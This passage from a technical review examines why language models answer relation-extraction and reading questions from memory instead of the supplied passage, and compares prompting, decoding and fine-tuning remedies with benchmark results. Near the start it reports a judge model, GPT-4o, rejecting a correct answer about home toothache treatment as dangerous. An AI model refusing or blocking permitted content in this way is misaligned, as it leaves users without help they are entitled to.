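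Another model, Kimi K3, identified these errors, and the choice of judge can affect such results. On a scale from 1 to 5, Kimi K3 scored texts based on false triples 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones. The difference was 0.18 points when DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the same texts, but its scores agreed less well with those of human markers. A judge can also make the error it is meant to detect. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o rejected an answer about treating toothache at home because the advice was dangerous, although the answer matched the passage.

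*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026) tested five newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. On multiple-choice questions with a false passage, only about a third of their responses pointed out the conflict. When the models had to use false documents in realistic tasks, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible false claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible. The prompts didn't say which source to follow, so a memorised answer wasn't necessarily an error and the results don't give an override rate.

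No published study appears to measure how often current models answer from memory instead of the passage when a pair has several true relations. The 2023 test by Lo and colleagues gives only a rough upper limit for older models. Newer tests mostly use false statements, so their results could be too high or too low for true relations. A passage saying that Pitt produced *Moneyball* doesn't contradict the model's memory that he starred in it, which should make the model less likely to override the passage. But if the model answers "starring" anyway, there is no contradiction to flag, so the user gets no warning.

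## Correcting the error through the prompt

Changing the prompt is usually the first remedy to try, because it works even with commercial models whose weights and probabilities are hidden. Methods range from adding a few words to running the model several times. An example for comparing them is the passage "Brad Pitt was one of the producers of *Moneyball*", with the question "What is the relation between Brad Pitt and *Moneyball*?" and the answer choices "actor", "producer", "director" and "not stated". The correct answer is "producer", and "actor" would be an override.

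### Wording

Zhou and colleagues compared a plain prompt with several alternatives. For the example, with the options following each question, they would be:

| Prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | Brad Pitt was one of the producers of *Moneyball*. What is the relation between Brad Pitt and *Moneyball*? |
| Attributed | The same, but the question ends "based on the given text?" |
| Instruction | The plain prompt, after "Identify the relationship between two entities from a list of options." |
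| Opinion | Bob said, "Brad Pitt was one of the producers of *Moneyball*." What is the relation between Brad Pitt and *Moneyball* in Bob's opinion? |

The opinion prompt is based on the idea that a model may answer a factual question from memory, but can find out what Bob thinks only by reading what he said. To produce the instruction, a language model wrote candidates from a few solved examples, and a program kept the one that scored best.

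To create conflicts over relations, the researchers used Re-TACRED, a relabelled version of TACRED. For each pair of entities, they picked a random sentence that stated a different relation between two other entities of the same types, then replaced those entities with the original pair. For instance, Gates and Microsoft might be put in a sentence about someone suing a company. They kept only the items for which the model could name the original relation without being given a sentence. For question answering, they replaced the answer in the passage with another name, as Longpre and colleagues had done.

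The table gives the memorisation ratio for each prompt. The last three rows add worked examples to the prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, relations | GPT-3.5, questions | Llama 2 7B, relations | Llama 2 7B, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.5% | 35.2% | 81.6% | 44.6% |
| Attributed | 24.6% | 16.6% | 83.5% | 26.4% |
| Instruction | 17.1% | 17.7% | 75.1% | 20.2% |
| Opinion | 20.5% | 11.0% | 75.4% | 16.4% |
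| Opinion and instruction | 15.9% | 9.1% | 72.8% | 15.1% |
| Plain, with factual examples | 20.6% | 53.3% | 69.4% | 41.1% |
| Plain, with counterfactual examples | 14.8% | 7.0% | 16.2% | 8.4% |
| Opinion and instruction, with counterfactual examples | 11.6% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 5.2% |

Changing the prompt's wording helped much less with relations than with questions. The best combination cut GPT-3.5's ratio from 22.5% to 11.6% for relations and from 35.2% to 3.0% for questions. The phrase "Based on the given text" halved the ratio for questions but slightly raised it for relations in both models.

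One possible reason is that a model can copy the answer to a question from the passage, but has to translate a sentence into a relation label. Some errors on the relation items may also have nothing to do with memory. When an item's original label is "no_relation", a model that gives this answer is counted as having answered from memory, although it may have failed to find the relation in the sentence. When Wang and colleagues reused the items, they removed every one whose original or new label was "no_relation".

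The instruction for relations doesn't mention the passage, yet it lowered GPT-3.5's ratio by more than the attributed prompt or the opinion prompt did. Part of the gain may therefore come from making the task clearer rather than from directing the model to the text.

More forceful wording doesn't reliably improve scores. Sun and colleagues compared a weak instruction ("Try to answer based on"), a neutral one, and a strong one ("You MUST strictly and exclusively use"). Switching from the weak instruction to the strong one raised Mistral 7B's average score across several kinds of task from 45.7 to 49.5, but lowered OLMo2 7B's from 45.2 to 30.8. Mistral's score also fell, from 57.8 to 53.9, on questions about passages that plausibly contradicted the model's beliefs.

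### Wording when no relation is stated

The same prompts also made models decline to answer more often. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news, 50 of which the supplied documents didn't answer. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 chose "I don't know" for 30.6% of the unanswerable questions. With the opinion and instruction wording, it did so for 87.8% and still answered all the answerable ones correctly.

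Llama 2 improved only from 14.3% to 36.7%. Three worked examples raised its score to 91.8%, but accuracy on the answerable questions fell to 43.5%, compared with 88.7% for the plain prompt without examples. A tester who adds "not stated" to the options should therefore also check how often the model gives that answer when the passage does state a relation.

### Worked examples

Worked examples had the largest effect on Llama 2, but only when they were counterfactual, with passages that contradicted familiar facts and answers that followed the passages. Counterfactual examples reduced its ratio for relations from 81.6% to 16.2%, even with the plain prompt. Factual examples reduced it only to 69.4%, and they made GPT-3.5 worse on questions. A model can answer a factual example from memory, so these examples don't show it whether to use its memory or the passage.

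The researchers included up to 16 examples in the prompt, chosen for their similarity to the item being tested. Llama 2 still did poorly overall, with an F1 for relations that never exceeded 42 out of 100.

For pairs with several true relations, the examples don't have to be false. Clint Eastwood is better known as the director of *Mystic River* than as its composer, so a suitable example would be:

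> Clint Eastwood wrote the music for *Mystic River*. What is the relation between Clint Eastwood and *Mystic River*? Options: actor, composer, director, not stated. Answer: composer.

But if the answer to every example is the less familiar relation, the model may learn to avoid the familiar one. Zhou and colleagues checked for a similar problem in question answering by restoring the original passages. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5's answers contained the correct one 93.6% of the time after counterfactual examples and 92.1% without examples, so the examples did not reduce accuracy. They report no such check for relations. It is safest to include some examples whose answer is the familiar relation, such as one in which Eastwood directed the film.

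### Replacing the names

If the names trigger the memorised relation, hiding them should prevent the error. Wang and colleagues, whose example had GPT-3.5 call Bill Gates a founder instead of a visitor, did this in four steps:

1. **Replace the names with placeholders.** The passage becomes "subject_entity was one of the producers of object_entity".
2. **Ask the model for two similar entities for each name.** It might suggest Matt Damon and George Clooney for Pitt, and *The Blind Side* and *The Social Network* for *Moneyball*.
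3. **Define the placeholders.** The definition lists each original name among the similar ones, in random order: "Assume that subject_entity is one of Matt Damon, Brad Pitt and George Clooney, while object_entity is one of *Moneyball*, *The Blind Side* and *The Social Network*."
4. **Put the definition before the new passage and ask the question.** The question is now about the relation between subject_entity and object_entity.

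The definitions give the model each entity's type but not its exact identity. On the filtered Re-TACRED items, this method reduced GPT-3.5's memorisation ratio by up to 17.6 points compared with the prompts of Zhou and colleagues. It also had the highest F1, with and without a task instruction.

The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without definitions, the model no longer gave memorised answers (the ratio fell to 0), but F1 fell from 71.8 to 37.9 because the model couldn't tell whether a placeholder stood for a person, a company or a city. When the original names had the same position in both lists, the ratio rose significantly, probably because the model could match them up again. Leaving the original names out of the lists prevents this matching and still gave better results than the ordinary prompts.

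The method removes the model's associations with a particular pair of entities, but not its associations with entities of that kind. Pitt, Damon and Clooney are all best known as actors, so "actor" is still the natural guess for the relation between any of them and a film. The Gates example has the same weakness, because the similar entities, Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos, also founded companies, but GPT-3.5 still changed its answer to "visitor".

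A simpler version replaces each name with its type and a number, as in "Person1 was one of the producers of Film1". *Improving LLM’s Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* used such labels in conversations based on triples from a knowledge graph. A language model, QwQ 32B, listed every entity with its type, then rewrote the conversation and the triples with the labels. A language model can recognise that "RDJ" and "Robert Downey Jr." refer to the same person, which a simple search-and-replace cannot do.

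The researchers' measure, LLM-KAT, removes one entity from a triple and asks another model which words in the reply fill the gap. For (*Moneyball*, produced by, X), the correct words would be "Brad Pitt". The score is the overlap between the extracted words and the missing entity, from 0 to 100:

| Model writing the reply | Real names | Anonymised names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 76.0 | 76.4 |
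| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 83.9 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 85.6 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.6 | 90.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 85.2 | 91.2 |

The smallest models barely improved, while the others gained about 4 to 6 points. Some of this gain may come from the scoring, because a model can lose points for shortening "Robert Downey Jr." to "Downey", but a label such as "Person1" has no short form.

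LLM-KAT also checks whether the reply contains the right entity, not whether it states the right relation. If a reply says that Person1 starred in Film1, the extracting model might still accept Person1 as the producer. In a test with 20,000 texts that didn't answer the question, that model wrongly extracted an answer from 21%. But one of the paper's examples does involve a relation, in which a model assumed that Julia Roberts was married to Tom Hanks when it was given their real names, but not when the names were anonymised.

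More detailed instructions are an alternative to anonymisation that takes less computation. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to use only facts that the triples directly support raised the 7B model's score by 3.1 points, while anonymisation raised it by 0.3. In the 14B and 32B models, anonymisation helped about twice as much as the instructions, and using both worked best at every size. But anonymising the data took 12 hours on four graphics processors, compared with 2.3 hours for writing the replies. In relation extraction, the two entities are usually already marked, so an ordinary program can replace most of the names with almost no computation.

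### Breaking the task into steps

Another approach is to have the model find the relevant text before it names the relation. Lo and Lim, with their colleagues, used three prompts for a harder task, in which a model had to connect two entities in a news article through a chain of DBpedia relations. Adapted to the example, the prompts are:

1. Find the sentences in this passage that explain the relation between Brad Pitt and *Moneyball*.
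2. Link both names to their DBpedia entries.
3. Using only the sentences found in step 1, name the relation.

On 120 tasks, these steps reduced the average distance between text-davinci-003's chains and the correct ones from 0.37 to 0.29, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 the maximum. The share of chains in the wrong format fell from 46% to 35%, while the share of relations that broke DBpedia's rules fell only from 34% to 30%. GPT-4 reached a distance of 0.17 with a single prompt, so a better model helped more than the extra steps.

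The researchers didn't measure whether these steps reduce overrides, and they didn't use them in their test of single relations, where ChatGPT answered "owner" for Hanks and Playtone. There is some reason to expect the first step to work. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, Mistral 7B copied the relevant sentence from a passage about as accurately when the passage contradicted its beliefs (F1 of 77.3) as when it agreed with them (76.7).

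The third step is more doubtful, because the extracted sentence still contains the familiar names. If a longer passage also has a sentence about Pitt acting in the film, the model may extract that one instead. A program can at least confirm that the extracted sentence appears word for word in the passage, and a person can then see which text the answer came from.

### Comparing the passage with memory

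The most elaborate method has the model write down what it knows before it reads the passage closely. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, proposed the following steps:

1. The model lists the kinds of knowledge it needs to answer the question.
2. It writes a short text on the subject from memory, based on that list.
3. It breaks this text into separate facts, such as "Brad Pitt starred in *Moneyball*".
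4. A program divides the supplied document into chunks and selects those closest in meaning to these facts, whether they agree with them or not.
5. The model answers from the selected chunks and judges whether they are reliable and sufficient. If not, it adds material from the full document and answers again, reasoning step by step.

The researchers tested the method on questions whose passages contained substituted answers, and compared it with two of the prompts from Zhou and colleagues. Accuracy on one of the datasets, SQuAD, was:

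| Model | Plain | Attributed | Opinion and instruction | FaithfulRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 69.5% | 73.4% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.3% | 72.9% | 70.5% | 78.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.2% | 70.2% | 69.3% | 85.7% |

On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several facts, FaithfulRAG was also the best of these for Llama and Mistral, but the attributed prompt did slightly better for Qwen (78.7% against 78.0%).

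Zhang and colleagues also sorted Llama's errors on both datasets. In some cases the model kept its memorised answer, and in others it gave up that answer but took a wrong one from the passage. The average error rates were:

| Prompt | Kept the memorised answer | Misread the passage | Other errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.0% | 6.2% | 10.2% | 31.3% |
| Attributed | 11.0% | 8.7% | 14.0% | 33.7% |
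| Opinion and instruction | 9.1% | 9.0% | 10.1% | 28.1% |
| FaithfulRAG | 8.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 18.5% |

The attributed prompt reduced memorised answers but increased errors overall. The prompt with the opinion and instruction wording also reduced memorised answers, but additional misreadings offset almost half of that reduction. Judging by the memorisation ratio alone would therefore overestimate how well both prompts work.

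Ordinary step-by-step reasoning, used in place of the full method, did not improve on the plain prompt. Llama's average accuracy on four datasets was 64.8% with step-by-step reasoning, about 67% with the plain prompt and 81.9% with the full method. The researchers suggest that ordinary reasoning makes the model less likely to rely on a passage that contradicts its memory.

FaithfulRAG was designed for documents that contradict the model's memory, and it could reinforce the error when several relations are true. If a document mentions both Pitt's acting and his producing, the memorised fact "Brad Pitt starred in *Moneyball*" is closest to the sentence about acting, so step 4 may select that sentence. When the passage is only one sentence long, there is nothing to select, so the method offers little beyond a second attempt.

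### What is known about newer models

The relation results for these prompts come only from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The tests of FaithfulRAG and anonymisation used models from 2024 and 2025, but they measured answers to questions and replies in conversation.

For 2026 models, the best evidence supports a short, explicit instruction. In the test by Jeripity Venkata, all five models followed an instruction that began "Based ONLY on the following document" and also told them not to use prior knowledge. Most of them had little room to improve, since only Llama 4 Maverick had failed to follow the false sentence in more than 5% of cases without the instruction.

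The same experiments show that a prompt shouldn't repeat the model's earlier answer. When the message began by stating that answer, the share of answers that followed the document fell from 96.0% to 80.2% for DeepSeek V3 and from 84.7% to 70.0% for Llama 4 Maverick. It hardly changed for GPT-5.5 (98.4% and 98.2%).

An instruction works less well when the answer requires more than copying. GPT-5.2, for example, dropped 31 points in the multiple-choice test by Sun and colleagues, so the near-perfect results for copied names may not carry over to relations.

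### Choosing a prompt

A sensible starting point is a prompt that names the passage as the only source, defines the relations, includes "not stated" among the options and starts a new conversation for every passage. For the example, it could read:

> Use only the passage below. Which relation does it state between Brad Pitt and *Moneyball*? Choose "actor" if it says he performed in the film, "producer" if it says he produced it, "director" if it says he directed it, or "not stated" if it says none of these. Passage: Brad Pitt was one of the producers of *Moneyball*.

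If the model still makes too many errors, their pattern suggests what to try next:

| Remaining errors | Next prompt to try |
|---|---|
| They match memory and mostly disappear with invented names | typed labels such as "Person1", or placeholders defined by similar entities |
| They match memory but remain with invented names | worked examples that include both the frequent and the rarer relation |
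| They don't match memory, and the passages are long | extracting the supporting sentence first |
| The model names a relation when the passage states none | worked examples with the answer "not stated", alongside others that do state a relation |

The opinion prompt is easy enough to include in any comparison, but asking for Bob's "opinion" may lead a current model to comment on whether Bob is right. FaithfulRAG is worth its extra model calls mainly for long documents that contradict what the model has learned.

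Each prompt should be tested on the same passages, including those that state the frequent relation. In the earlier example with 200 pairs, the model made 30 errors towards the frequent relation and 8 in the opposite direction. A new prompt that changes these figures to 10 and 28 has removed two-thirds of the apparent overrides, but the total number of errors is still 38. The model is probably avoiding the frequent relation instead of using the passage.

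## Correcting the error while the answer is generated

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a decoding procedure then picks one. Greedy decoding, the ordinary method, always picks the most probable token. Changing the decoding procedure does not alter the network, unlike the attention-head interventions described earlier.

### Context-aware decoding

Most of these methods build on context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023). The program runs the model twice, with and without the passage, and favours the tokens that the passage made more likely:

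adjusted score of y = (1 + α) log p(y | c, q) − α log p(y | q).

Here y is a possible next token, c is the passage, and q is the question plus what the model has written so far. The program then converts the scores into probabilities. α sets the strength of the correction, and an α of 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose a passage says that Brad Pitt produced *Moneyball*, and the only options are "starring" and "producer". In this invented example, α is 1:

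| | Without the passage | With the passage | Calculation | After CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starring | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55² / 0.90 = 0.34 | 14% |
| producer | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45² / 0.10 = 2.03 | 86% |

The passage had multiplied the odds of "producer" against "starring" by about 7, which wasn't enough to overcome the prior. With α at 1, CAD applies that factor twice. CAD therefore suits a model that uses the passage but gives it too little weight. If the model lost the word "produced", the runs with and without the passage would give the same probabilities and CAD would change nothing.

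Shi and colleagues tested CAD on LLaMA 30B, an early open model, with α set to 1. Accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, which asks questions about entities using passages with substituted answers, and from 25.8% to 50.6% on MemoTrap, which asks for familiar proverbs with an unusual last word.

### Why a fixed correction goes too far

Now suppose the passage does say that Pitt starred in the film. The model gives "starring" a probability of 0.99 without the passage and 0.95 with it. Ordinary decoding gets this right, but a strong correction doesn't:

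| α | Probability of "producer" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 88% |

The model's prediction was slightly less certain with the passage than without it, perhaps because of unusual wording. The probability of "producer" rose from 0.01 to 0.05. CAD treats this fivefold increase as evidence and amplifies it, even though the probability is still tiny.

Lowering α helps here, but the model could produce exactly the same probabilities when it favors the frequent relation over the one the passage states. If the passage said that Pitt produced the film and the model still gave "starring" a probability of 0.95, an α of 3 would correct the error. No rule based only on these probabilities can distinguish the two cases.

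In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) tested CAD with Llama 3 70B on NQ-Swap and on NQ-Synth, a set of questions whose passages they had edited to agree with the model's own answers. CAD raised accuracy on NQ-Swap from 51.6% to 79.6% but lowered it on NQ-Synth from 88.2% to 64.0%.

### Setting the correction case by case

AdaCAD, by Wang, Prasad and colleagues, replaces the fixed α with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the passage, recalculated for every token. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

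In the second example, the divergence is only 0.01, so "starring" stays at 95%. In the first, the divergence is 0.12, which raises "producer" from 45% to 51%. This is just enough to change the answer, but 51% is far below the 86% that CAD gives. AdaCAD avoids most of CAD's harm by correcting less, so it will also leave some overrides uncorrected.

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed COIECD, which first tries to detect a conflict, in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*. They assume that a passage that agrees with the model's memory won't change the model's uncertainty much. For each candidate token, COIECD compares how surprising the token is after the passage with the entropy of the model's prediction without the passage. Tokens whose difference falls outside a permitted range count as conflicting. At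 the researchers' setting of α = 1, these tokens get the CAD score and the others keep their ordinary one.

However, the entropy is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it cancels out when the method turns the differences into relative values. The method then mostly tests whether more than one token is still likely after the model reads the passage. At the published setting, the most likely token counts as conflicting with any other token whose probability is at least a quarter as high. The first example (0.55 and 0.45) meets this condition, so COIECD applies the full correction. The second (0.95 and 0.05) doesn't, so COIECD leaves it unchanged. It would also make no correction if the model gave 0.95 to the frequent relation and 0.05 to the one the passage states.

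The results with Llama 3 70B fit this analysis:

| Decoding | NQ-Swap (conflict) | NQ-Synth (no conflict) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD, α = 1 | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| COIECD | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

AdaCAD loses little when there is no conflict, but keeps only 40% of CAD's gain when there is one. The obvious alternative is to use CAD with a smaller fixed α. Wang, Prasad and colleagues tuned α separately for five question-answering datasets and found that the best values were 0.25 or 0.5. With Llama 3 8B, tuned CAD still averaged less than AdaCAD (59.2% against 62.6%).

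### Finding the words the model ignored

CAD removes the whole passage from the second run. CoDA, a method from Zhang and colleagues, who also proposed the overshadowing law, removes only the words that the model seems to be ignoring. It works in three steps:

1. **Mask part of the prompt.** If the question asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning, the program might hide "African".
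2. **Compare the predictions.** The program checks which answers become more or less likely when the word is hidden, and whether any plausible answers appear only with the full prompt. From this it calculates a score that indicates whether the rest of the prompt is overshadowing the word. If not, it tries another word.
3. **Subtract.** Once it has found an overshadowed word, it subtracts each answer's log-probability under the masked prompt from its log-probability under the full one.

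In the passage about Pitt, the word to find would be "produced". Masking that word matches the problem more closely than removing the passage, because it keeps the names and the rest of the sentence.

The last step corrects more strongly than CAD, since it ranks answers only by how much the hidden word raised their probability. With the numbers from the second example, "producer" would win with a score of 5 against 0.96. CoDA excludes answers with less than a hundredth of the top probability, but "producer" would pass that test. The method therefore depends on detecting overshadowing correctly.

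Zhang and colleagues report gains of 27.9% on their own Overshadow dataset, 13.1% on MemoTrap and 18.3% on NQ-Swap. These are percentage points over greedy decoding, and each is the best result for its dataset:

| Test | Model | Greedy | CoDA | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadow, random tokens | Mistral 7B | 21.6% | 49.5% | 27.9 |
| MemoTrap, proverbs | Llama 2 7B | 28.8% | 41.9% | 13.1 |
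| NQ-Swap | Llama 2 7B | 8.5% | 26.8% | 18.3 |

On the other three parts of MemoTrap, the gains were 5.5 to 9.2 points. Even with CoDA, Llama 2 got almost three-quarters of the NQ-Swap questions wrong. The researchers didn't compare CoDA with CAD, so the results don't show whether searching for the ignored word works better than removing the passage.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later studies disagree about which method works best. Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, proposed a method that also considers how certain the model is with and without the passage. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, trained a small classifier to predict conflicts from the model's attention. Their method, DCRD, uses contrast only when the classifier predicts one. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026),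 in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, proposed ARR, which can move the answer towards either the passage or memory. All three studies tested Llama 3 8B, with these average accuracies:

| Decoding | Khandelwal and colleagues | Zhou, Li and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 60.4% | 67.7% | 35.4% |
| CAD | 49.1% | 60.2% | 13.2% |
| COIECD | 58.6% | 69.9% | 21.9% |
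| AdaCAD | 62.5% | 71.0% | 32.1% |
| CoCoA | 71.7% | not tested | 23.5% |
| DCRD | not tested | 77.1% | not tested |
| ARR | not tested | not tested | 40.6% |

Each new method scores highest in the study that introduced it. CoCoA beats greedy decoding by 11 points in one study and trails it by 12 in another. The datasets and scoring differ between studies, so only comparisons within a column are fair. CAD with α at 1 is worse than greedy decoding in all three studies.

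Part of the drop in the last column comes from the form of the answers. Jiang and colleagues accepted only exact matches, and strong contrast made Llama 3 keep writing after it had answered. When asked which country has the most pyramids, it wrote a sentence about Sudan instead of "Sudan". Qwen2.5 stopped too early, giving "Alexander" for "Alexander Fleming", and Mistral sometimes produced rows of underscores. For relations, a tester can avoid these problems by applying the formula to each complete option and choosing the one with the highest score.

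The correction also had little to fix, because greedy decoding gave the memorised answer only 1% to 5% of the time when the passage was false and the model knew the right answer. Jiang and colleagues count following the false passage as a failure, but it is the desired result for someone who wants the model to report what the passage states.

This difference in aims matters when choosing a method, because ARR shifts the answer towards the model's memory whenever the passage leaves the model less certain than before. This happens in the first example, where ARR would lower the probability of "producer" from 45% to 39%.

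*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) proposes a method, NWCAD, with a similar drawback. If the two runs roughly agree and the model is confident without the passage, NWCAD uses the run without it. This rule protects a correct memory from an irrelevant passage, but in relation extraction it would preserve the override. At the published settings, NWCAD would answer "starring" in the first example.

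Tao and Agrawal's results also raise doubts about how much contrast contributes. NWCAD used it for only 1% to 2% of tokens and otherwise chose one run or the other. In a small test on 100 NQ-Swap questions, the full method scored 51%, compared with 52% for ordinary decoding with the passage.

The effect of CAD and AdaCAD also depends on the length of the answer. Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues tested both methods on legal texts in *CoCoLex* (2025). Both improved short answers taken from contracts but made longer texts less faithful to their sources on three datasets.

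### Cost and access

CAD and AdaCAD need two runs of the model for every token. CoDA needs another run for each part of the prompt it masks. Zhou, Li and colleagues measured 0.50 seconds per question for CAD, 0.52 for AdaCAD, 0.96 for DCRD and 2.4 for COIECD. These times vary with the setup. For example, *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) reports 0.45 seconds for COIECD on short answers and 3.22 on news summaries. The extra time should be small for a relation label of one or two words, because both the prompt without the passage and the output are short.

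A bigger obstacle is that all these methods need the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and DCRD also needs the model's attention, so Tao and Agrawal couldn't apply any of the decoding methods to GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2. With a fixed list of relations, a tester could instead generate many answers and apply the formula to each relation's share of them, but rare answers would make the result unstable. For example, if an answer appears once instead of twice in 100 attempts without the passage, the ratio that CAD amplifies doubles.

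Contrasting the two runs is also less effective when a model reasons before answering, because both runs include everything the model has written so far. Once it has written "the passage says he produced the film", the run without the passage contains that information too, so the two runs' predictions differ little.

### Use on relations

No published test of these decoding methods has a model name the relation between two entities. NQ-Swap changes an entity, MemoTrap changes the end of a proverb, and Overshadow uses random tokens and questions such as when an event happened. Zhou, Li and colleagues built their own test from triples, but changed the second entity and kept the relation. The closest evidence is from 2022, when Wang and colleagues used an earlier form of the same idea, subtracting a prediction based only on the entities' names. This helped with relations, but in models built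 for relation extraction.

Anyone trying CAD on relations should start with a small α, such as 0.25 or 0.5, and choose the final value using entity pairs that aren't in the main test. As with prompts, those pairs need passages for both the frequent and the rarer relation.

CAD can wrongly lower the probability of the option "not stated". A model may well choose this option when it has no passage, and CAD then treats that choice as a prior to correct. Suppose a passage states no relation, and the model gives "not stated" a probability of 0.90 without the passage and 0.60 with it, while "starring" gets 0.10 and 0.40. Ordinary decoding gives the correct answer, but CAD with α at 1 gives "starring" a probability of 0.80. One way to avoid this is to have the model first decide, with ordinary decoding, whether the passage states a relation, and to use CAD only to choose between the relations.

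## Correcting the error through training

Training changes a model's weights, so it can reduce overrides without a special prompt or extra model runs. It can also change how the model behaves on other tasks. The common method is to build passages whose answer differs from the memorised one and reward the model for giving the passage's answer.

Most researchers build such passages by making a fact false. For example, they take the triple (Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom), write a passage about the footballer, and replace "United Kingdom" with "United States". The second entity changes and the relation stays the same. To train a model to name relations, a developer would do the opposite and keep both names while choosing a passage that states a less familiar relation:

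| Part of the item | Text |
|---|---|
| Passage | Clint Eastwood wrote the music for *Mystic River*. |
| Question | Which relation does the passage state between Clint Eastwood and *Mystic River*? |
| Options | actor, composer, director, not stated |
| Answer to reward | composer |
| Answer to discourage | director |

This passage is true, so training on the item doesn't teach the model anything false about the film. None of the studies below trained models on items like this one. Two trained models to name relations but varied the entities' names, and the others varied the answers to questions.

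### Which passages to train on

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, introduced an early version of the recipe, called knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT). They tested it on Google's T5 and PaLM models, which had 3 billion to 540 billion weights, using questions from four datasets. The models learned to respond differently to four situations:

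| Passage | Answer the model had to learn |
|---|---|
| States the true answer | the true answer |
| Altered to state another answer | the altered answer |
| Doesn't answer the question | the model's own closed-book answer |
| No passage | the model's own closed-book answer |

In one altered passage, the officials who dissolved the Warsaw Pact met in Russia instead of Hungary. The researchers then tested the models on altered passages, using questions that all the original models could answer from memory. After KAFT, the largest PaLM model followed these passages 24 times as often as after ordinary fine-tuning, so the ordinary version can have followed them at most about 4% of the time.

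The ordinary version did so badly partly because of its training data. It had to give the true answer even when the passage didn't contain it, which rewards a model for ignoring passages. Removing such items helped even without any altered passages:

| Training data, without altered passages | PaLM 62B followed the passage | T5 XXL followed the passage |
|---|---|---|
| True answer required with every passage | 15% | 37% |
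| True answer required only if the passage contains it | 20% | 51% |
| Same, with a stricter check that the passage supports it | 33% | 54% |
| Same, without the dataset that had the most doubtful passages | 52% | 69% |

Distant supervision has the same flaw, so anyone training a model on its labels should clean them before adding special examples. KAFT's third rule needs to change for relation extraction, where the model should learn to answer "not stated" when the passage states no relation.

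Training on correct labels can still weaken a model's reliance on the passage. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) followed Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral models with about 7 billion weights through instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with good responses. Reliance on the passage first rose and then fell. On questions about invented world events, Llama 2 followed the passage 40% of the time at first and almost 90% early in training, after which the rate gradually declined. Across the tests of conflict, its rate rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. Scores on standard benchmarks kept rising, so they would not have revealed the problem.

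The explanation is that models need the passage for some training examples but can answer others from memory. If a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, a model needs it to identify Emmy's instrument, but if the passage is about Einstein, the model can answer from memory. Examples like Emmy's cause most of the error at first, so they dominate training and the model learns to use passages. Then examples like Einstein's dominate, and the model can reduce the remaining error by relying on memory. Goyal and colleagues derived this pattern mathematically for a one-layer network. In the full-sized models, the decline in passage use persisted both when they kept only training examples that came with a passage and when they told the models to prioritize the passage.

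Those models are old, and post-training has since moved different model families in opposite directions. But the explanation suggests a risk for training on relations. A collection of ordinary sentences will contain many passages like the Einstein example, such as one saying that Eastwood directed *Mystic River*, where a model can get the label right from the names alone. The developer should include enough passages with rarer relations, and test copies of the model saved during training as well as the final one.

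General instruction data won't supply these passages. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), Wang, Bai and colleagues found that few examples in any of the three instruction datasets they examined depended on supplied text. They marked those that did with a special token, which taught models to focus more on the user's text whenever the token appeared. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) instead adds questions with false passages to the training data. Goyal and colleagues warn that adding such examples helps mainly on similar tasks, so training on false capitals may not fix errors about relations.

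### Making the names less informative

The two methods developed for relation extraction change how a network represents names. Before its first layer, a model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Wang and colleagues, who also devised the prompt that replaces names with placeholders, blur the embeddings of the two entities:

1. For each name, find the names with the most similar embeddings, such as Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos for Bill Gates.
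2. During training, replace the name's embedding with a random mixture of its own and its neighbours' embeddings.
3. When using the trained model, replace the embedding with the centre of the region that these mixtures cover.

Like the placeholder definitions, the mixture keeps the entity's type but obscures its identity. The training objective is the usual one of predicting the correct relation. The researchers trained RoBERTa, an older language model, on TACRED and tested it on EntRED, a version of TACRED with replaced names. These are the F1 scores:

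| Training method | Original names | Replaced names |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.1 | 62.3 |
| Names hidden | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Names swapped at random for others of the same type | 66.6 | 65.8 |
| Names blurred | 70.8 | 68.0 |

Blurring recovered about two-thirds of the performance the ordinary model lost when the names changed, and it barely lowered performance on the original names. Hiding the names removed the gap between the two tests only by making the model worse on the original one.

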